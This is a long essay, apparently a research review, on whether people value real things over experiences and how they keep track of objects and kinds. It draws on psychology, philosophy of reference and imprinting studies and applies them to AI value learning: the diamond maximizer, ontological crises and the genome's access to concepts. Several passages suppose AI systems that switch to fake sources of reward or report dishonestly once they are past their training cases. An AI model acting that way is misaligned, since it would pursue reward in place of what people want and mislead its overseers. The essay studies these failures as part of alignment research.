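These experiments were part of an argument about well-being, meaning what makes a life good for the person living it. Turner and Pope's argument is about what people value, which may be different. For example, a parent might be willing to die to save a child without thinking that dying would be good for the parent.

People do seem to judge a person's well-being mostly by that person's state of mind. Kneer and Haybron (2024), in *Happiness and well-being*, found that it mattered far more than outside conditions to whether people called someone "happy" or said they were "doing well" or had a "good life". An earlier study by Haybron, described in *The Folk Concept of Happiness, Revisted*, had a more mixed result. Its subjects read about someone whose life was going terribly but who believed it was going well, and judged this person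 to be happy but to lack well-being. Neither study asked whether people would accept such a delusion about their own children.

Which answers count as mistakes also depends on whether the question is about well-being or value. Some of the philosophers in Löhr's study rejected Nozick's experience machine with replies such as "I cannot ignore my husband and son". In an argument about well-being, this reply is a mistake, because Nozick stipulated that nobody would need looking after. But it expresses the kind of motive Turner and Pope have in mind. Telling people to ignore their families excludes the objects they are most likely to value for their own sake.

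In Weijers's 2018 surveys, 42% of 140 Americans recruited online said that the best thing for them would be to enter a machine permanently. Another 101 read that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and would be out of reach either way, and 68% of this group would enter. Family and friends are apparently a good part of why people would stay in the real world. However, a hedonist would predict a similar change, because life without family or friends is also much less pleasant.

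### Copies of cherished things

A perfect copy looks and feels exactly like the original. If people cared only about the sensations an object gives them, they should be happy to swap the original for the copy.

Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom tested this on young children in *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (2008). They used a conjuring trick to convince the children that a machine could copy any object. Children were less willing to accept a copy in place of an attachment object, such as a blanket they slept with, than in place of a favourite toy. In another experiment, children often valued something that had belonged to Queen Elizabeth II more than its copy, but they did not prefer the original of a different kind of valuable object.

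Later studies suggest that adults value some objects partly because a particular person had contact with them. In *Celebrity contagion and the value of objects* (2011), George Newman, Gil Diesendruck and Bloom found that people's willingness to buy a celebrity's possessions depended heavily on how much the celebrity had touched them. Expected resale value also played a part, so people wanted the objects partly as a means to money. Newman and Bloom's *Art and authenticity* (2012) found that people value an original painting over a perfect duplicate partly because the artist had contact with it and partly because it records a unique creative act.

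In *Seeing a Work of Art Indirectly*, people imagined travelling to see a painting as famous as the *Mona Lisa* and being unable to look at it directly. They sometimes preferred a reproduction to an indirect view of the original. They also preferred seeing the original in a mirror to seeing it on a live monitor, although both would show the real painting.

The children's choices are good evidence that they wanted more than the look and feel of a blanket. They are weaker evidence that the children wanted more than comfort, because a child may get more comfort from a blanket when they know it is the original. A stricter test, like the two buttons, would make the child choose between keeping the original while believing it is a copy and keeping a copy while believing it is the original.

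Such attachments are also rather unlike the goal of a diamond maximizer. A maximizer that counts carbon atoms would assign a perfect copy of a diamond the same value as the original, and a higher value to having both. The child's preference depends on the blanket's history, which inspecting its atoms would not reveal.

### Drugs, pornography and comforting falsehoods

Yudkowsky was right that people also have many motives about their own inner states. Addictive drugs are the clearest example. A person who injects heroin knows that nothing good has happened in the outside world, yet some people sacrifice their jobs and their children's welfare to keep doing it. Their behavior resembles that of Olds and Milner's rats.

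It isn't certain that people with addictions value the pleasure, though. The neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge have argued since 1993 that drugs can make people "want" a drug more and more without liking it any better. If so, some addicted people are pursuing an experience they no longer much enjoy, and many of them say they wish they could stop. Addiction would then show that people can be strongly motivated to pursue something that serves nothing they value, not even pleasure. That would be a concern for anyone who hopes to copy the human design.

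Biologists call an artificial object that triggers an instinct more strongly than the natural one a *superstimulus*. In classic examples from Niko Tinbergen's work, some birds preferred to sit on an oversized artificial egg rather than on their own. Pornography similarly arouses people who know that nobody is there, so sexual arousal evidently responds to certain sights and sounds whether or not they come from a real partner. But this response can coexist with love for a real person. The same viewer may love a particular person, and would be appalled to learn that this person had been a recording all along.

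People come closest to pressing the cruel button when they hold on to comforting falsehoods. Many people at risk of Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited illness, choose not to take the test that would tell them whether they will get it. This may be reasonable, since the result wouldn't let them prevent the disease. A dog owner who notices a lump and puts off seeing the vet for fear of bad news is in a different position, because the delay protects the owner's peace of mind by putting the dog at risk. This is very like pressing the cruel button, even though the owner probably loves the dog.

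### How many people, which objects and how strongly

The first step of the argument requires only that some people value something outside their own minds, and it would be strange to deny that any do. How common such people are depends on what the alternative offers. About 90% of Rowland's participants chose reality over an experience machine when doing so wouldn't make them less happy, and about 45% of Weijers's students chose it when the machine was much more enjoyable. Most participants were students or Americans recruited online, and all were answering questions about hypothetical machines.

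The evidence is strongest for particular people and things connected with them, such as a husband, a son or an old blanket, and much weaker for kinds of things. None of these experiments found anyone who wanted the world to contain more diamonds or more dogs, regardless of who owned them.

The strength of the preference may matter most to an AI designer. Human care for real things often decides between two equally pleasant lives and sometimes leads people to give up a good deal of pleasure, but fairly often they choose the pleasure instead. An AI that preferred real diamonds only when pictures of diamonds brought no more reward would switch to the pictures as soon as they brought slightly more.

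## How people keep track of things whose nature they do not know

A child who prefers the real dog to a film of it must still be able to identify the same dog tomorrow, after the dog's fur is cut, and ten years later, when biology lessons have changed the child's idea of what an animal is. Turner and Pope's argument assumes that people can do this reliably without knowing what the dog ultimately consists of.

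A particular thing, such as someone's dog, may be easier to keep track of than a kind of thing, such as diamond. Psychologists have studied how people track both. Their work on particular things begins with infants, who know almost nothing about what anything is made of.

### Following one object

Spelke, Kestenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Spatiotemporal continuity, smoothness of motion and object identity in infancy*, showed four-month-olds a stage with two narrow screens and a gap between them. Some infants saw a cylinder slide behind one screen, cross the gap and slide behind the other. Others saw a cylinder go behind one screen and, two seconds later, a cylinder come out from behind the other, with nothing crossing the gap. Adults say there is one cylinder in the first case and two in the second. Infants tend to look longer at what is new to them, so the researchers then removed the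 screens and timed how long the infants looked at one cylinder and at two. The times suggested that the infants had reached the same conclusions as adults. In other experiments, an object went behind a wide screen and reappeared at a time that didn't match its speed, and the researchers found no sign that infants used this to decide how many objects there were.

People can follow an object's path without knowing what the object is. Xu and Carey (1996), in *Infants' Metaphysics*, found that ten-month-olds still relied on paths where an adult would also use appearance. In one experiment, a toy duck came out from one side of a screen and went back, then a ball came out from the other side and went back, and this was repeated several times. An adult would expect two toys behind the screen. The experimenters sometimes secretly took one away before removing the screen, and an infant who expected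 two toys should have looked longer when there was only one. But 15 of the 16 infants looked longer at two toys, for an average of 10.3 seconds compared with 7.3 for one. Infants who had never seen the toys come and go had much the same preference, so the others had apparently not worked out from watching the duck and the ball that there were two toys. Infants of this age did seem to expect two if the experimenters began by bringing out both toys at once for about three seconds. By 12 months, infants no longer needed this help.

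Xu and Carey suggested that infants start with one very general concept, a bounded physical object, and learn about ducks and balls later. *Infants' ability to use object kind information for object individuation* supports this with a different task, in which a toy duck stood on a toy car. The 10-month-olds didn't divide the pile into two objects unless they saw the duck move separately from the car, while the 12-month-olds could do so without seeing it move.

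Some researchers doubt that these experiments show infants tracking objects. *Why Not Just Features?* argues that infants who pass may only have learned how familiar patterns of shape and colour tend to change, without any notion of separate objects. If so, tracking begins later than the experiments suggest, but older children and adults can clearly do it.

*Motion, identity and the bias toward agency* reports that, over a few seconds, both infants and adults rely more on an object's path than on its features to keep track of it. But an infant who falls asleep can't follow an object's path, and neither can a family that leaves its dog in kennels during a holiday. To recognise something that has moved while nobody was watching, people have to use its features.

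### Recognising someone and feeling sure who it is

Brain injuries show that recognition involves more than matching features. People with *Capgras delusion* believe that an identical-looking impostor has replaced someone they know, usually someone close to them. *Capgras syndrome* (Hirstein and Ramachandran, 1997) describes DS, a 30-year-old man who had spent three weeks in a coma after a traffic accident. DS told the researchers that the man who had brought him looked exactly like his father but was not his father. On the telephone, he accepted both his parents as genuine.

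DS could tell faces apart fairly well. When he saw two photographs and had to say whether they showed the same stranger, he was right 14 times out of 16. But he seemed to lack the usual emotional response to familiar faces, which normally make people's fingers sweat slightly more than unfamiliar ones. The researchers found a statistically significant difference in five of the six students they tested for comparison, but in none of their three sessions with DS. They suggested that the accident had cut the link between the parts of his brain that process faces and the parts that produce emotion. On this account, he saw his father's face without the warmth he expected to feel, and concluded that this must be someone else.

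His father once announced that the impostor had gone to China and the real father was back, and this worked for about a week.

The failure can also occur with a person's voice but not their face. *Auditory Delusional Misidentification* (Shaw, Durrant and colleagues, 2024) describes a 70-year-old woman in hospital during the COVID-19 pandemic who was convinced that an impostor was speaking to her on the telephone, but who had no trouble recognising her husband in a photograph.

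Missing warmth can't explain every case, because some patients misidentify people they would never have felt warmly about. *Cognitive neuropsychiatric analysis of an additional large Capgras delusion case series* (Currell, Werbeloff and colleagues, 2019) describes 34 cases from London medical records. Thirty involved a relative or partner, but seven involved other people, such as neighbours and, for one patient, the population of Great Britain. Most of the 34 patients also had other delusions, so they are an uncertain guide to how healthy people recognise each other.

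Still, DS's mistake suggests that he cared about more than how his father looked. Otherwise, the man in front of him would have been as good as the original. Instead, he wondered whether his real father was paying this man to look after him. His idea of his father was still about his father, but he failed to connect it with the person in the room. Apparently, someone can continue to care about the right individual while treating that individual as a stranger.

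In *A Mental Files Approach to Delusional Misidentification* (2015), the philosopher Sam Wilkinson suggests that when we meet someone, we open a mental file and begin to fill it with information. The file is about whoever caused us to open it, even if much of what we put in it turns out to be false. On this view, DS still has a file on his father but doesn't retrieve it when he sees him.

If a child's concept of a dog were a list of properties, learning enough biology might leave the child with a concept of something else. If it is a file, "consists of cells" is just another entry. (This describes what the mind does, and it doesn't tell us how a brain does it, which is what anyone hoping to copy the trick would need to know.)

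Adults' judgements fit the idea fairly well. Rips and Hespos (2015), in *Divisions of the Physical World*, review a study in which people read about a machine that copied every particle of a lion called Fred, destroyed the originals and assembled the copies somewhere else. Participants judged the result to be Fred more than 90% of the time, although it contained none of Fred's matter. When some of the particles were copies from another animal, they did so less than half the time. People seem to go by whether the later lion came from the earlier one in the right way, and they can believe in such a connection without knowing much about how it works. (The children who refused duplicates of their blankets had a different choice, because the original still existed.)

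The rule people use depends on the type of thing. In another study that Rips and Hespos describe, all the parts of an object were gradually replaced, and somebody put the old parts back together elsewhere. When the object was a creature like a starfish, seven-year-olds and adults thought the one with new parts was the original. When it was a star-shaped paperweight, they chose the one with the old parts.

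People track substances less well than objects. Infants can track up to three solid objects behind a screen, but they lose count of piles of sand. A diamond maximizer's goal is about a substance, so tracking one particular stone would not be enough.

### Words for hidden natures

Two philosophers argued in the 1970s that people can talk about a kind of stuff without knowing what it is. Hilary Putnam's version, published in 1975, imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps has a long chemical formula, abbreviated to XYZ, instead of H₂O. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart, so an Earth man, Oscar, and his double on Twin Earth might have had the same thoughts and feelings about what they both called "water". Yet Putnam held that Oscar's word referred to H₂O and his double's to XYZ, because each had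 learned the word from samples of the local liquid and used it to mean whatever was the same stuff as those samples.

Saul Kripke gave a similar account in lectures that became the book *Naming and Necessity* (1980). People called certain samples gold, and the word came to refer to the substance those samples were made of, which turned out to be the element with atomic number 79. Iron pyrites looks like gold but was never gold. If we discovered that gold only looked yellow because of a trick of the light, it would still be gold.

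If this is right, it supports Turner and Pope's second step, because people can think about something without knowing its nature. It also suggests a way to define diamond for an AI, by showing it some diamonds and asking for more of the same stuff.

Samples alone can't fix what a word refers to, because each sample belongs to several kinds at once. Every sample of diamond is also a sample of carbon, of crystal and of things that people put in rings. Philosophers call this the *qua problem*, after the Latin for "as". Something else has to determine which shared nature matters, and an AI that learned from samples would need that too.

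What a word refers to also doesn't determine what its speaker wants. A thirsty traveller from Earth who reached Twin Earth in 1750 would use "water" to refer to H₂O, but would probably be delighted with XYZ as long as it was safe, because the traveller would only want something to drink.

### Raccoons, tea and swamp water

Putnam and Kripke relied mostly on their own judgements about imaginary cases. In the 1980s the psychologist Frank Keil presented some such cases to children. In one story, doctors shaved a raccoon, dyed it black with a white stripe down its back, and gave it a sac of smelly liquid. Keil then showed the children a picture of what looked like a skunk and asked what it was.

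Kindergarteners, aged about five or six, mostly said the raccoon was now a skunk. Seven- and eight-year-olds gave mixed answers, and nine- and ten-year-olds mostly said it was still a raccoon. Children of every age agreed that a coffeepot could become a bird feeder if somebody cut it up and rebuilt it, so the older ones weren't just reluctant to let anything change. They seemed to think that a raccoon has some inner nature that doctors can't alter by changing its looks, though they could hardly have said what that nature was.

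Younger children have some idea of this too. They didn't accept that a change of appearance could turn an animal into a plant. In 1991 Susan Gelman and Henry Wellman reported that four- and five-year-olds thought a dog without its fur would still be a dog, but a dog without its blood and bones would not.

Children usually love a dog well before they would pass Keil's raccoon test, which suggests they can love a particular dog without a mature understanding of what makes something a dog. Rips and Hespos cite evidence that four- and five-year-olds already distinguish individuals by their history. For example, they think one Winnie-the-Pooh doll may know about events that an identical doll doesn't.

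Adults classify things by their hidden natures less consistently than Putnam's story might suggest. In 1994 Barbara Malt asked students to estimate how much H₂O various liquids contain. Their average estimate was about 91% for tea, which people don't call water, and about 69% for swamp water, which they do. Whether people call a liquid water evidently depends on where it comes from and what they use it for, as well as on its chemistry.

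Defenders of Putnam can reply that a cup of tea is mostly water, and that we call it "tea" because that word is more informative. This reply works well for tea, but it explains less well why something with so little H₂O should count as water at all. Kevin Tobia, George Newman and Joshua Knobe (2020) found that people often say the liquid on Twin Earth is water in one sense and not in another. If "water" does have two senses, it may be a mistake to ask which is correct, and a goal that mentioned only "water" would be ambiguous.

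People also disagree about whom a name refers to. Kripke imagined that Kurt Gödel, famous for proving that arithmetic is incomplete, had stolen the proof from an unknown man called Schmidt. If someone has heard only that Gödel proved the theorem, their use of "Gödel" might refer to the man who wrote the proof or the man who stole it. Kripke thought it obviously referred to the man who stole it, because the speaker's use of the name goes back to him through a chain of other speakers.

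In 2004, Edouard Machery and colleagues presented stories like this to students in New Jersey and Hong Kong. The New Jersey students gave Kripke's answer a little over half the time, and the Hong Kong students about a third of the time.

The philosopher Genoveva Martí objected that the researchers had asked people for a theory of names rather than watching how they use them. Barry Lam tested Cantonese speakers in California with new stories in their own language and found no significant difference from English speakers. The dispute over culture continues, but the deep division among the Americans may be more awkward for Turner and Pope. But the speaker in the story knows only one fact about a dead stranger, whereas a parent who learned that somebody else had written their daughter's prize essay would hardly wonder which girl was their daughter.

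### Jade and diamond

Jade is one case in which a kind of thing people valued turned out to have an unexpected nature. The Chinese had carved and prized nephrite for thousands of years when another green stone, jadeite, began to arrive from Burma in quantity in the eighteenth century. In 1863 the French chemist Alexis Damour showed that the two were different minerals. Nephrite is mainly a silicate of calcium and magnesium, and jadeite is a silicate of sodium and aluminium. Both are still called jade, and the finest jadeite now costs far more than nephrite.

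If "jade" had meant only the same stuff as the old samples, jadeite would not have counted as jade. Putnam mentioned "jade" as a word that covers substances with two different hidden natures. The philosopher Joseph LaPorte has since argued that Chinese craftsmen could tell that jadeite was something new and chose to extend the word to it. On his view, they could have refused without being wrong about jade, because their earlier use of the word hadn't settled whether it applied to jadeite.

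Laboratories now grow diamonds that most traders can't distinguish from mined ones by eye. They have the same composition as mined diamonds but a different history. *From Ashes to Diamonds* (Calvão and Bell, 2021) reports that the US Federal Trade Commission removed the word "natural" from its definition of a diamond in 2018. By then, the cost of growing a diamond had fallen from about $4,000 a carat in 2008 to between $300 and $500. The mining company De Beers started selling lab-grown stones as a cheaper line, without the grading reports it provides for mined ones. One of its executives said lab-grown stones shouldn't be priced as though they were inherently rare or precious.

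Buyers who insist on mined diamonds over lab-grown ones can't be choosing by composition or looks, since the two kinds share both. Many may care only about resale value or what the neighbours will think. But some people prefer a lab-grown stone because nobody had to dig it out of the ground, and this too is a preference about where the stone came from.

Memorial diamonds are an even clearer case. Companies make them from the carbon in a dead person's hair or cremated remains. Calvão and Bell describe a young Canadian they call George, who fell to his death in the Swiss Alps in 2002. His mother sent some of his ashes to one of these companies and wore the resulting diamond on a necklace. His sister thought scattering the ashes in a park would have been more natural, and said she would throw the stone into the ocean when she inherited it. When the necklace went missing a year later, their mother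 took it as a sign that George had moved on.

A jeweller could have sold her a chemically identical stone for her necklace, but it would not have replaced hers, because it mattered to her that the carbon came from George's body.

These cases largely support the critic who knew of nobody who values diamonds as chemistry defines them. Another reader replied that the argument doesn't need diamonds, because people also value dogs, other people and nature. That reply is enough to defend the claim that people value real things, but it doesn't show that they value kinds of things by their hidden nature, as the diamond maximizer must.

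A better example of valuing a kind is someone who gives money to protect whales they will never see. They would presumably not be satisfied with convincing mechanical whales, so they care about more than how a whale looks. But they would find it hard to say exactly what a whale must have inside to qualify as one, and they have probably never needed to.

### Learning that the world consists of atoms

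Jadeite was a fairly small surprise. In *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012), Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory and AI, considers a much bigger one. A household robot's goal is to collect spare change, and its world model contains coins, furniture and people. A prankster replaces this model with one based on particle physics. The robot can't find any coins in the new model, so it crashes.

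People have also learned that the world consists of particles, and most of them have kept functioning. Wei Dai's explanation is that they still use their old model of the world, which contains themselves, other people and what he calls dumb matter, and have added a few rules about when to consult physics. For example, a doctor can use chemistry to relieve a patient's pain without deciding which movements of particles are pain.

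If Wei Dai is right, people's values survive new physics because people hardly ever have to translate them. They might not be able to do otherwise, if people can value only what they can comprehend. The carbon-counting AI failed because it discarded the model in which its goal made sense. An AI that kept its old model alongside the new one might avoid this particular failure, provided it had some reason to keep using the old model when the new one predicted better.

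Wei Dai doubted the strategy would work in a future where people might have many copies of themselves or merge into group minds. One commenter gave the example of someone who wants to give everyone's views equal weight. It isn't clear what this person should want once a voter can make a thousand copies of themselves before an election.

The present version harms some people. One commenter on Wei Dai's post reported distress of the kind Arbital describes. They had been depressed for about two weeks after concluding that the universe has no meaning. They recovered by deciding that they cared about things because their genes and brain made them care, and that this was good enough. Another commenter couldn't see the difficulty, and had never had trouble eating apples after learning that they were made of atoms.

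Apples are real even though they aren't among the basic ingredients of physics. People may find it harder to cope when something turns out not to exist at all. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, imagines a devout Christian who helps the poor because the Bible says so, then stops believing in God. She may keep helping them out of common decency. Pärnpuu notes that people usually have several reasons for what they do. Someone may disapprove of stealing because it is dishonest, because it is illegal and because a thief once robbed them. Losing one of these reasons would probably make no difference, whereas a machine with a single written goal has no other reasons to fall back on.

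Other goals can't survive in any form. Pärnpuu's example is the goal of finding your sister when you don't have one.

### What counts as getting it right

Wei Dai asked whether anyone knew of a person who had successfully come through an ontological crisis. A commenter asked how he would define "successfully" and gave the example of free will. When people learn that their brains are physical systems, some deny it, some revise their idea of free will to fit, and some decide that free will doesn't exist. These people can't all have carried the old idea over correctly unless any outcome counts as correct. In that case nobody could fail, so their success would be no evidence of a skill worth copying.

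The same difficulty is present in de Blanc's attempt to make a machine do it. The agent in de Blanc's corridor believes there are four positions and then learns that there are five. De Blanc's method matches each new position with one or more old ones. It looks for the matching that lets either model stand in for the other as accurately as possible, predicting both what happens when the agent moves and what its sensors register. Each new position then gets the score that the old goal gave to its match, or an average if there is more than one. If φ(*t* | *s*) is the weight that new position *s* gives to old position *t*, the new score is

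*U*new(*s*) = Σ φ(*t* | *s*) × *U*old(*t*), summed over the old positions *t*.

De Blanc's program ran ten times from random starting points, and the best matching it found gives these scores. The bottom row uses the same matching for a goal that de Blanc didn't discuss.

| New position, from the left | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching old position | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally | 3 | 4 |
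| Score if the old goal was position 4, the right-hand end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Score if the old goal was position 3 | 0 | 0 | about 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

An agent that wanted to be at the right-hand end still goes there, which de Blanc counts as a success because it agrees with "our intuitions". But an agent that wanted to be at position 3 goes to new position 4. That is right if the goal was to stand one step from the right-hand end, and wrong if it was to stand third from the left. These were the same place in the old corridor, so the old goal doesn't determine which was meant. The method still has to produce one answer, and there is no clear intuition to check it against.

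Arbital's questions about carbon-14 and about how much to care about chimpanzees have the same form. Arbital suggests separating such borderline cases from the basic task of carrying the value over to ordinary carbon, which would remain even if carbon had no other isotopes.

That distinction weakens the circularity worry. DS is wrong that his father is an impostor, whatever he and his doctors think, because the man in the room has a continuous history going back to DS's childhood. It is nearly as clear that most ordinary members of a kind belong to it. After jewellers learned that diamond is carbon, they went on calling almost all the same stones diamonds. If they had started calling charcoal "diamond" instead, we would have good reason to think they had made a mistake. For jadeite, chimpanzees and free will, there is no such check, and people seem to decide the answer as much as they discover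 it.

Our examples may also be too easy. Bayesian Investor's *Ontological Crises* (2018) observes that writers on the subject usually pick crises that most people would know how to resolve. Anyone who judged human reliability from these examples would overestimate it.

Whether people seem to have kept track of something depends on who is judging. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* imagines meeting an eighteenth-century altruist who is deciding whether to eat meat and wants to know whether animals have souls. A helpful modern answer might ignore souls and talk about whether animals can suffer. But a commenter objected that our ideas about moral status may be just as confused as the idea of souls. Another thought such confusion less likely now than in the eighteenth century, because science has advanced so far and major upheavals have become rarer. The reply was that physicists were also very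 satisfied with their picture of the world in the late nineteenth century, shortly before it collapsed, and that better predictions don't guarantee a truer account of what exists.

When Chinese craftsmen decided that jadeite was jade, they were deciding what they themselves would value, so nobody else's wishes could make their choice wrong. An AI would lack this advantage. Its goal is supposed to match what people want, so it could make an equally reasonable decision about a borderline case and still be wrong. The AI could ask its programmers, but Arbital warns that it would then have to find them in its new model of the world, which is another case of the original problem. This case may be easier, though, because programmers are particular people, and humans keep track of particular people better than anything else.

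## What the genome can and cannot build in

A child has all its genes at conception, long before it has any concept of a parent or a dog. Yet those genes build a brain that almost always ends up caring about somebody. In July 2022, Turner argued that this is harder to explain than it looks.

Turner compared genes to engineers who want an AI to value trees. Even if the AI will learn a concept of "tree" much like ours, the engineers can't write a program before training that will later read off how many trees the AI believes there are. They don't know how the AI will represent the concept (the unknown representation problem). This is *information inaccessibility*, the difficulty of locating a concept before it has been learned.

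According to Turner, a person's world model is probably in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, where the detailed connections probably start out more or less random. Experience then determines which neurons represent "family" or "death". Even the broad area that processes language varies from person to person. So genes can't contain an instruction to connect the neurons for "death" to fear, because no neurons represent death before experience, and nothing fixes in advance where those neurons will be.

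Genes can connect circuits to the senses because the nerve cells leading from the eye are in predictable places. They could build a circuit that releases reward in response to the outline of a cute face. Genes also help build the whole adult brain, including its concept of death, but only in the sense that engineers build a trained network by choosing the training method and the data. Making those choices doesn't enable engineers to tell when the network is representing trees.

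Turner listed things that genes probably can't build a detector for, including thoughts about one's family, thoughts about cheating on a partner, the difference between real and fictional things, plans to wirehead, and ontological shifts. If Turner is right, when a child learns that animals are made of cells, no inborn program detects the shift and carries the child's love for the dog over to the new ontology. Pope's explanation for why the love survives resembles Wei Dai's. Pope thinks a learner always has many overlapping ontologies, so its values have had to work across several of them long before it hears about cells.

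The essay offers three possibilities, at least one of which must be true.

| Possibility | Who favours it |
|---|---|
| 1. Information inaccessibility has a solution that AI designers could use, and genes already use it. | Neither side (it would surprise Pope) |
| 2. Genes get around it in a way that AI designers can't copy. | A commenter whose objection is described below |
| 3. Genes can't directly reach most of the interesting concepts in a person's head. | Turner and Pope |

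Turner thought that either the first or the third possibility would be enormously important for alignment. The first would mean there is a trick to copy. The third would mean people come to love their families without an inborn detector for thoughts about family, so fairly simple inborn mechanisms must be enough to produce that love.

His confidence in the third has changed over time. At first he gave less than a 4% chance that evolution had produced a circuit that checks whether someone is thinking about other people. After a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he put the chance that genes have access to several interesting mental events at about 8%. In August 2022 he lowered it to 3%, partly because of a 1950s dispute about animal behaviour. Konrad Lorenz had called the pecking of newly hatched chicks innate. Daniel Lehrman replied that earlier research had traced it to movements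 the chick makes inside the egg, and that people who call a behaviour innate tend to stop looking for its cause.

In October 2024 Turner raised the figure to 30% because of gradient routing, a way of training artificial networks that steers some of what they learn into a chosen region. That multiplies the odds by about fourteen, from roughly 1:32 to 3:7. This is a big change to base on a discovery about artificial networks, and Turner added that it isn't clear whether genes can do anything similar. The earlier figures apparently depended a good deal on nobody having thought of a workable mechanism.

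### Picking out a concept by example

The commenter thought that genes would not need a concept's address if they could specify what it responds to. Suppose they stored ten pictures of trees. Once the brain had developed, some process could show it the pictures, find the neuron that responded most strongly and connect that neuron to whatever the genes specified. If *a*ₙ(*x*) is how strongly neuron *n* responds to picture *x*, the process would choose the *n* with the largest total *a*ₙ(*x*₁) + … + *a*ₙ(*x*₁₀).

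Genes surely don't store pictures, but the commenter expected much more compact cues to be enough. For death, the cues might be that it follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep, and leaves other creatures unable to do anything. The cues needn't settle every case. Cultures may disagree about whether ghosts exist, as long as each has a concept of death which implies that a dead lion won't kill you.

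This runs into the qua problem again, since ten pictures of trees are also ten pictures of plants. The commenter more or less accepted that, and thought people's values become unclear in unusual cases because a few examples from our ancestors' surroundings never set a sharp boundary.

Turner agreed that such genes could exist in theory, but the proposal reminded him of many AI alignment ideas that have no obvious flaw at first and then fail when tried. He gave a 4–8% chance that methods like this explain much of human mental life. He also thought that some of the cues for death were as inaccessible to the genome as death itself. For example, a child has to learn what powerlessness is, so the genome would first need a way to locate that concept. And since the commenter expected genes to pick out only a few concepts, Turner asked why this wasn't just the third possibility. That seems fair,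 and much of the disagreement may be about how many concepts count as a few.

Another supporter of Turner's view noted that adults often have to explain to children that death is bad and that a dead person isn't just asleep. If genes connected the concept of death to fear, children should become afraid as soon as they had the concept. People might dislike death simply because it would prevent nearly everything else they want. They would also hate to have an arm turn into a balloon animal, though they can hardly have evolved a specific aversion to that.

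A different reader suggested a simpler mechanism, in which an inborn circuit detects faces, stores the one the child sees most often in early childhood and links it to reward. This would attach adopted children to their adoptive parents rather than their biological ones, as actually happens. Turner accepted that genes could do this, but said that it still wouldn't locate the concept of family. He is right, though a baby can love its mother without having that concept.

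Even if picking by example works in people, the commenter didn't find this reassuring about AI. The method resembles the simplest proposal for the diamond in the vault, which is to train a reporting system on cases where the owner knows the answer and hope that it stays honest in the others. That might work while a mind's concepts are roughly like ours, but a much more capable mind may have stranger ones. People treat a coin toss as chance, but a mind with enough computing power could model the spin and the air currents and might not need the concept of chance here. The commenter therefore chose the second possibility, but would rather have said that the human solution doesn't scale.

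### The argument from people born blind

Concepts may form in similar places across people's brains. Most sighted people's brains detect edges in one area and shapes in another, and might store the concept of a person at a fairly predictable position relative to those two areas. Genes could then build a circuit that checks that position.

Turner replies with the case of people born blind. Their brains are organised very differently, so their concept of a person would probably be somewhere else, and the circuit would be checking the wrong place. If the circuit were an important cause of caring about others, people born blind should care less about others, but they don't. So the circuit either plays no important part or doesn't exist, and Turner thinks it doesn't exist.

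This is a good argument against any circuit that relies on a concept being in a fixed place. As the commenter pointed out, it doesn't refute picking by example, because a search can find a concept wherever it is. But the examples would have to include voices, touch or smell, since stored pictures of faces would be useless to a brain that has never received visual input.

### How a chick finds its mother

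Nobody has found the human mechanism, but biologists understand a simpler case fairly well. Newly hatched chicks, ducklings and goslings learn to recognise and follow their mother, a process called *filial imprinting*. Their genes can't encode what their particular mother looks like.

McCabe (2019), in *Visual Imprinting in Birds*, reviews evidence that imprinting has two parts. Researchers destroyed a small region of the forebrain in chicks that had already imprinted. Chicks trained on a coloured box or cylinder lost their preference for it, but chicks trained on a stuffed jungle fowl, which resembles the ancestor of domestic hens, kept some of theirs. Some of the attraction to the fowl therefore came from outside the damaged region and didn't depend on having learned about that particular object.

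The researchers then took the stuffed fowl apart and showed chicks the pieces. The head and neck seemed to matter most, and later work narrowed this down to the arrangement of eyes and mouth. The preference is crude. Chicks with no visual experience also approached a stuffed duck, and even a stuffed polecat, which is a predator. They have other crude preferences. Freeland, Emmerson and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing preferences for adult versus juvenile features in young animals*, found that newly hatched chicks go towards things that are red and large.

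The original evidence about the head was rather indirect. According to *Unlearned visual preferences for the head region in domestic chicks*, it relied partly on chicks having shown no preference between a whole stuffed hen and a hen's head mounted on a box. In *Face detection mechanisms*, Kobylkov and Vallortigara (2024) report more direct evidence for an inborn face detector, namely brain responses specific to faces in young chicks that had never seen one. They add, however, that influential studies of monkeys suggest primate face areas may not develop unless the animal sees faces. Human newborns prefer faces, but most of those studied were more than a few hours old, so some very fast learning may contribute, according to *The Evolution of Social Orienting*.

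The inborn preference leads the chick to approach something hen-like, and the chick then learns to prefer that particular object. Looking at an object for as little as 15 minutes can be enough to form this learned preference, according to *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting*, and the preference is stronger if the object is of a kind that chicks approach anyway.

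A hen looks different from the side and from behind, so the chick also has to learn that these are views of one thing. Two experiments in McCabe's review suggest how. In one, chicks saw either a red or a yellow object and could then press a pedal to see either colour. After 15 minutes with the first object, they worked to see the new colour. After 30 minutes they still tended to prefer the new colour, but after an hour they chose the familiar one. This early preference for novelty might lead a chick to look at its mother from several angles before it comes to prefer what is familiar. In the other experiment, chicks saw two objects in quick alternation, about seven seconds each, or in turns of half an hour. Those that had seen the quick alternation were slower to learn to tell the objects apart afterwards, as if they had treated the two as one object. That would help a chick learn to recognise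 its mother, since two views that alternate quickly usually belong to the same hen.

A chick's genes supply a rough description of a hen and a tendency to learn, soon after hatching, about whatever fits that description. This is nearly always the mother in a nest, but it can be a ball in a laboratory. Chicks exposed to a green ball and then a blue one, or the reverse, came to prefer the second ball after long exposure to it. In a later experiment of this kind, the first preference returned after the chicks had spent three days alone.

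So imprinting gets around the address problem, and the imprinted animal attaches to one individual, as a child who loves a dog does. But imprinting is poor evidence that a mind can value an object and not just its appearance. As far as anyone can tell, a chick that follows a ball has found what it was looking for. None of these experiments gave the chick a choice like the one between the kind and the cruel button.

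### How a vole comes to prefer its partner

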